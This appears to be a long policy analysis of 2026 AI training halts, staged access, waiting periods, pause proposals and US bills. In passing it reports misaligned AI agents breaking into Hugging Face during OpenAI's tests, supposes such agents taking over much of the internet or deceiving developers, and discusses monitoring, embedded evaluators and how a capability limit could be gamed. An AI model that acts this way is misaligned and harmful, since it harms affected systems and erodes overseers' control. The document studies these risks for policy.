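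News reports often confused the training delay with the measures on releases and internal use. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quoted the passage on releases and internal use but applied the six-week period to them. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported a delay in training, despite its headline. CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) led with the paused releases, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, was about training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) distinguished between the two.

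Anthropic will begin training the model in January at the earliest, and the public will presumably wait months longer for it. Describing this only as a six-week release delay would wrongly suggest that the model will be finished in January and that work on more capable models is going ahead as usual, when training, the most expensive part, has not started.

How much the release pause and the training delay help depends on the danger. A hospital worried that criminals will use the next Claude model to attack it benefits from the release pause now, but benefits from the training delay only from the date that model would otherwise have come out. The release pause does little to stop AI systems from building stronger successors, because Anthropic could use a withheld model in its own research. The training delay and the limit on internal use address that risk directly.

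### Staff moves and the 14-day wait

In the months before the essay, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). Nolan reports that it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. The first group will stay indefinitely, whereas the engineers who moved in April were supposed to go back. These moves may matter more than the six-week delay because they could outlast it, and people working on safeguards in February are not working on the next model's abilities.

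Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could grow over time. The law Amodei proposes would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

How much progress Anthropic would lose by waiting to use a new model in research depends on how much the model speeds up that research. Mythos Preview raised the pace to 1.3 times normal, by a rough estimate, so a 14-day wait would lose about four days of progress. If a model doubled the pace, the same wait would lose 14 days of progress. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for 105 days before releasing Fable 5, so a two-week wait would have left 91 days of internal use.

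The wait is a more useful safety check than it appears from those numbers. Two weeks of use might reveal the sort of misbehaviour that the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed. The new rule covers research on improving later models, so staff could apparently spend the two weeks using a model for other work and studying its mistakes. They would still need to monitor it closely, because this work could also put Anthropic's systems at risk.

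### Whether the delays were worth much

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would use up nearly half of the three-month lead he estimated in May. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures the delay against the time needed to make superintelligent AI safe. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) puts that time at many years, and so considers Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but much too small. Both can be right, since a delay can use up much of a company's lead and still be far too short to make superintelligent AI safe.

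A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had delayed anything at all, since it might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the next weeks on their later training anyway. Another replied that the announcement was so public that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake delay. A third thought that Anthropic would not sacrifice its reputation for such a small gain. Both replies are reasonable but depend on guesses about people's motives. Internal records could settle the question if they showed when Anthropic had planned to start pretraining and what its chips did instead.

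Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay, eleven days after they began trading. The rise suggests that investors did not expect the company to lose much of its lead. However, rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, so the delay may have had little to do with the rise.

A halt can also help a company keep its staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and that more of its researchers would have left without the August pause. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had already left. Keeping staff offsets part of what a company loses by halting, without making the safety work less genuine.

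The companies mainly reply that they did give something up. OpenAI said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly sacrificed revenue or much of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short term, but said that at other times it does not. He called the safety standard Anthropic is trying to set for the industry "woefully inadequate".

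Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in comments Axios reported in August that slowing down should mean taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not waiting for a fixed period. This is a better measure of a halt than its length. All three halts meet it on paper, because each depended on safeguards as well as time. Yet in each case the company set the standard, decided when it had met it, and published too little for anyone else to dispute that decision. Anthropic says it will extend the November delay if its progress is unsatisfactory in January, but outsiders do not know what progress would be enough.

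### How the halts compare with staged access

Under staged access, a developer mainly loses the sales it could have made to customers without access. Anthropic recovered some of that revenue by charging Mythos Preview's partners high prices. A training halt delays future models, but the company loses no sales at first because it keeps selling its existing ones. The halt wastes the most time when chips and researchers have nothing else useful to do. Anthropic could use the chips it set aside for pretraining to run more reinforcement learning or serve customers, so the delay probably sets it back less than six idle weeks would.

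Almost nobody outside a company can see whether it is training a model. Anthropic disclosed its February rollback six months later, and its summer halt when it was mostly over. Access restrictions are easier to check. Anyone can find out whether a model is on general sale by trying to sign up for it. Confirming who is on a private list is harder, as the Discord group's undetected use of Mythos Preview showed, but partners and customers at least know whether they have access.

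METR's evaluators embedded at Anthropic should be able to find out whether pretraining has started. If the OpenAI training run that METR is examining is the one held back in August, METR could learn from the run's records what OpenAI changed before restarting it.

Only a training halt can directly delay a more capable model. The delay is at most about as long as the halt, unless the halt also holds up other work. It may be shorter if the company uses the time to prepare a better run, or later trains faster to catch up. Rivals need not wait, and Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week that Astra came out. OpenAI restarted the large training run it had halted, which was for a future version of Astra, six days before the first customers could use the current one.

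## Proposals for a pause, and whether staged access can replace one

The halts at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were each one company's decision about part of its own work. People who propose a pause usually want one that binds every leading developer. The best-known attempt to get one was an open letter in March 2023.

### The 2023 letter and what followed

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and a government moratorium if companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The request did not cover existing models or most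 other AI research, so people could have kept using GPT-4 during the pause.

No leading laboratory stopped, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, a signatory, announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. In December Google announced Gemini Ultra and reported that it beat GPT-4 on most standard tests.

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so in his view researchers would have learned little from them about aligning later ones. This is a fair point about technical research, but the signatories also wanted time to write rules, and writing rules does not depend on how capable the models are. When models with serious hacking abilities arrived in 2026, the US government still had no formal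 process for dealing with them.

### What the 2026 proposals would limit

On 4 June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic published a post about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. By their figures, reported in Fortune (2026), Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. The post described three possible futures. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic worried most about full self-improvement, in which computing power would determine the pace of progress, people would mostly check the models' work, and faults in alignment could grow from one generation to the next. Anthropic also thought a well-aligned model might find new ways to keep its successors safe.

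According to Scientific American, Anthropic's post suggested "a global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing development, with few details, and said the leading laboratories would have to take part. If so, Fortune went too far in describing the post as urging an industry-wide pause. Anthropic wanted developers to be able to pause together, but did not stop its own work. EM360Tech pointed out that the company was widening access to Mythos Preview that same week.

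In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use "pacing" to mean controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability arrive. Dean W. Ball, who signed the letter, wrote that most of the signers he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than the current one (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*).

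Amodei also wrote in his September essay that pacing did not mean halting training. His November outline for a law is more specific, and Lifland quotes the main provisions. A company that trained a much more capable model could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend this period substantially. The government could also block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. The waiting period would slow development, but the blocking power could stop one company's development entirely, so the outline would let the government impose the kind of halt that Amodei opposes as a general policy.

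On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Under their proposal, as described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. A developer would have to stop at the next limit only if it lacked those safeguards, so some developers might never have to wait.

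Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill on 23 September that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate with China.

| Proposal | What it would limit | For how long | Type |
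|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training systems stronger than GPT-4 | At least six months | Moratorium |
| Anthropic's June post | Frontier development, if developers agreed | Not specified | A way to slow down or pause later |
| July employee letter | The pace of automated AI development | Not specified | Preparation for a speed limit |
| Amodei's waiting period | Using a much stronger model to build its successors | 60 to 90 days per model at first | Speed limit |
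| OpenAI's capability limits | How far AI may exceed human ability | Until the developer shows adequate safeguards | Speed limit, or a pause for a developer without safeguards |
| AI Futures Project | AI research and development | While the US negotiates with China, and longer if they agree | Pause |
| Sanders's bill | Superintelligence | Permanently | Ban |

Amodei's waiting period is close to staged access because it restricts who may use a finished model and for what, but it makes the developer's own researchers wait.

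### How much time a waiting period would buy

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying delayed it by 37 days. Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are middle values from very wide ranges. Both estimates also depend on the same project's modelling, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

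The delay is modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model and lose only the extra speed of the new one. If each new model makes research 20% faster than the last, a 60-day wait sets research back by about ten days, and it takes many new models for the delays to add up to several months.

In September, Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, an agency would have to impose a wait of about 174 days to get even a one-year delay, roughly triple the shortest wait in Amodei's outline. The real figure would probably be higher, because each day of waiting added 2.6 days of delay in their 14-day case but only 2.1 in their 60-day case.

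Lifland also estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. That estimate is probably slightly too low. The 14-day wait would put off those capabilities by about two to four weeks if Anthropic kept it up for every new model. Limits on how a developer uses its own models may therefore slow self-improvement more than a short delay to one training run would.

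### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Two bills before Congress in December would give the government control of different stages. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November, then a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues compare the two bills.

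| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| When the main check takes place | Before release | Before internal use and before release |
| Who tests the model | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the company |
| Main power | A developer needs approval to release an advanced model | The Commerce Secretary can block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous |
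| Limits on the growth of capabilities | None that deals directly with pace | The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, can require them |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Party support | Democratic sponsor | Two Democrats and one Republican |

The MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing a model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, and written rules would improve on the improvised approvals of June. But a company that failed to get a licence would still have the model, and nothing in their account suggests that it would have to stop using the model in its own research. The bill may have other provisions on monitoring. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) supported making independent monitors inside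 AI companies compulsory.

The SAFE AI Act draft would let CAISI limit the pace of AI development directly. CAISI could hold a company to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to frontier model development, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as allowing a ban on fully automated AI research.

A limit on the growth of capabilities requires a reliable way to measure that growth. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress was too uncertain to show whether the company was staying below, say, 1.5 times its earlier pace. A limit on inputs, such as the computing power a company may spend on AI research, would be easier to check. Lifland prefers capping inputs to blocking models that pass a capability threshold, partly because judging whether a model is safe enough still involves a lot of contested opinion.

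The draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, CAISI could not limit the growth of capabilities until the middle of 2028. That wait is more than twice as long as the head start that Glasswing gave defenders. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately, though. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes these as "targeted" powers for stopping models that pose a serious and immediate danger, so officials probably could not use them to slow the whole industry.

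Anthropic had circulated a weaker bill of its own. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the leaked draft could make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent. In his outline six weeks later, Amodei called for power to block training and internal use as well as releases. The outline is the better proposal, but legislators will want to know which of the two Anthropic's lobbyists support.

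### The argument that staged access is enough

The argument rests on the idea that a model does harm only when somebody uses it, so a developer that controls use has no need to stop training. This is true of criminals who want to use a model to hack a bank, but not of the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's own tests. A supporter of staged access could answer that testing is also use and should be restricted too. But models also act during training, because reinforcement learning has them run code and attempt tasks. Controlling all use would then mean controlling training, and sometimes stopping it, as Anthropic did with its riskier training environments in the summer.

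Staged access also lets people keep benefiting from AI. Amodei thinks AI could cure most diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right, many people would die because of a year's delay. This is the best reason to hesitate before calling for a long pause. However, a pause in training would leave people with the models they already have, and researchers would probably take years to find everything those models can do in medicine. A pause would delay the additional benefits of the next models, which are much harder to estimate.

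Another argument for staged access is that a head start lets defenders prepare. Glasswing gave its partners about 30 weeks, but maintainers had not patched most of the open-source flaws by late November. More time would have helped, and a pause could provide it by delaying the next model and the new flaws it finds. A head start also helps only when defenders can fix the problem, as they can by patching a browser. There is no equivalent fix for a future model that deceives its developer.

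Finally, supporters of staged access say that a company that pauses alone hands its lead to less careful rivals. This is a serious objection to one company pausing, but it does not apply to a moratorium that binds every company, so it cannot show that staged access is better than every kind of pause.

### The argument that staged access is not enough

Critics reply that the worst dangers can arise before a model is released. Amodei himself worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. The danger is uncertain, since the incidents so far did little damage and Anthropic judged the risk from its own models to be low. But if it is real, limiting access to approved customers would not prevent it, because such a group could start inside a laboratory. In a coalition letter in September,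 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked the Senate for more examination of models before companies deploy them, internally as well as externally. This would extend staged access to the developer's own staff, and is a sensible response even for people who oppose a pause.

A pause would only partly address the risk of theft. A thief can steal weights that a company has never released, and a pause would not protect weights that already exist, only delay the creation of more valuable ones. That delay is worthwhile if the company uses it to improve its security, and Anthropic has given this as one of its reasons for delaying pretraining.

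The strongest part of the argument is that a developer can use a withheld model internally to build a better one, so the restriction gives the public less time than it seems to. But internal use can also speed up safety work. Noahpinion describes an experiment on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement in performance, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. A complete ban on internal use would therefore stop some of the work that a pause is supposed to make time for. Amodei's waiting period avoids this because it applies only to research that makes later models more capable.

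Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, suggested reversing staged access in a post that Willison (2026) quoted in June. The laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, and everyone else would get access. Howard argued that "by definition" the frontier could not then advance, and that no company would gain a dangerous advantage in power. He was pointing out that Anthropic had done the opposite of what its own worries implied, and did not himself want to slow AI down. The plan would not reliably do so, because the second-best laboratory could use the leading model to overtake the leader and advance the frontier. It would also give attackers the abilities that Glasswing kept from them. But Howard was right that staged access can widen the gap between a developer and everyone else.

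Some critics also object that sales to selected customers pay for the next model. Glasswing sales can hardly have paid for much, since even the free credits Anthropic promised its partners were tiny compared with the company's annual revenue. General sales provide far more money, and they continue during a pause, but a pause stops the company from immediately spending that money on training a stronger model.

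### Whether one company should pause alone

A company has good reasons to pause alone if it thinks its next model could be dangerous. It will not lose control of a model it has not built, whatever its rivals do. Pausing also requires a sacrifice, so it is more convincing than a statement of concern and may persuade governments and employees that the danger is real. Amodei provides some evidence for this. He says that new Anthropic employees tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He says this works to some extent even for a company that is not in the lead. If a smaller commitment can spread in this way, a pause might too.

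The usual reply is that competitors would carry on. A company with a three-month lead can delay the next level of capability by about three months at most, because a rival will have reached it by then. After that, the pause still reduces the company's own risks but no longer slows the frontier, unless others join in or the rival had relied on copying the leader's models. The company would also lose influence, because whoever has the most capable model finds new dangers first and has the most say over how to handle them.

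The strength of the arguments for and against a pause by one company depends on the pause's length. A company that pauses for less time than its lead over its rivals gives up relatively little and delays the next advance. Anthropic's six-week delay is an example, though it stops only pretraining. A pause of several years makes sense for one company only if it believes that building the model would be worse than letting a rival build it. Companies might prefer to slow down together, but Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

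### Amodei's objection to a full pause and his critics' replies

In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI's benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but did not say what evidence would persuade it.

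Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. If a year or two were enough, waiting periods and better safeguards might suffice. But Lifland expects it to take many years, far longer than any lead the US has over China, and therefore considers an international agreement necessary. Nobody has good evidence for either timetable. That uncertainty is a reason to prepare for a pause even if Amodei is more likely to be right, because companies and governments would need time to build the means of enforcing one.

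The mathematician Olle Häggström has a simpler objection. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, travelling at 90 km/h. Amodei proposes slowing down, but Häggström argues that the driver needs to stop. He first represented Amodei's proposal as slowing to 50 km/h, then changed the figure to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. The comparison works if the edge is close and the driver will get no warning. Amodei would presumably answer that testing each model gives a developer some warning, and that a pause would not reduce the uncertainty because researchers need capable models to study. The second point is less persuasive against a pause now, when by his own account current models offer an "almost endless" supply of insight.

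Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's belief that it has to be near the front to set a good example. Other companies may copy its safety practices, but they also respond to its speed. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field, but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. Outsiders can see which safety practices other companies have adopted, but not how much slower those companies would have gone without Anthropic, so the record is weaker evidence for the strategy than he suggests.

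### Checking that companies have stopped

A pause is hard to maintain if each company suspects that the others are secretly training. Amodei would rely on evaluators embedded at every frontier company, who could also check which model the researchers were using during a waiting period. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's SI Force (for "super intelligence") has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This could be a start, if the auditors can be independent of the companies that hire them.

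OpenAI's capability limits would need an agreed measure too. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. This training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay under the limit while its model became more dangerous.

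Anthropic's June post used arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for international checks. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union let each side's inspectors visit the other's bases and watch it destroy its missiles. Training is harder to inspect, because a company can use the same chips to train a new model one day and serve customers the next. Inspectors would need records of what the chips were doing, which a government might refuse to share for military or commercial reasons. Large data centres are difficult to hide, so a limit on the number of chips would be easier to verify than a limit on how they are used.

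### China

Amodei wants the US to seek an agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. He welcomed a hotline that the two governments set up in September for reporting AI incidents. Export controls may give American companies more room to slow down by making it harder for Chinese companies to catch up, but they may also make China less willing to accept further limits. Mowshowitz accepts both parts of the plan and thinks the US lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

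Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from through distillation and less advanced technology to steal. Anthropic's complaints about distillation and Moonshot's three-month rule for publishing weights give this argument some support. But nobody knows how fast Chinese companies would progress without American models to copy. They were only about three to seven months behind in late 2026, depending on the measure, so the US could lose its lead during a one-year pause even if China slowed considerably.

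Under the AI Futures Project's fallback plan, if China seemed determined to race whatever the US offered, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing, while the US tried to slow China down in other ways. This makes an early pause safer, since the US would risk only part of its lead and could end the pause if talks failed. But talks could take longer than the lead lasts. American and Soviet negotiators began discussing intermediate-range missiles in 1981 and took six years to reach a treaty, while the American lead in AI is a matter of months.

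Staged access needs no agreement with China, which is a large practical advantage. But its effect still depends on what Chinese developers do, since Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos did not bind Moonshot.
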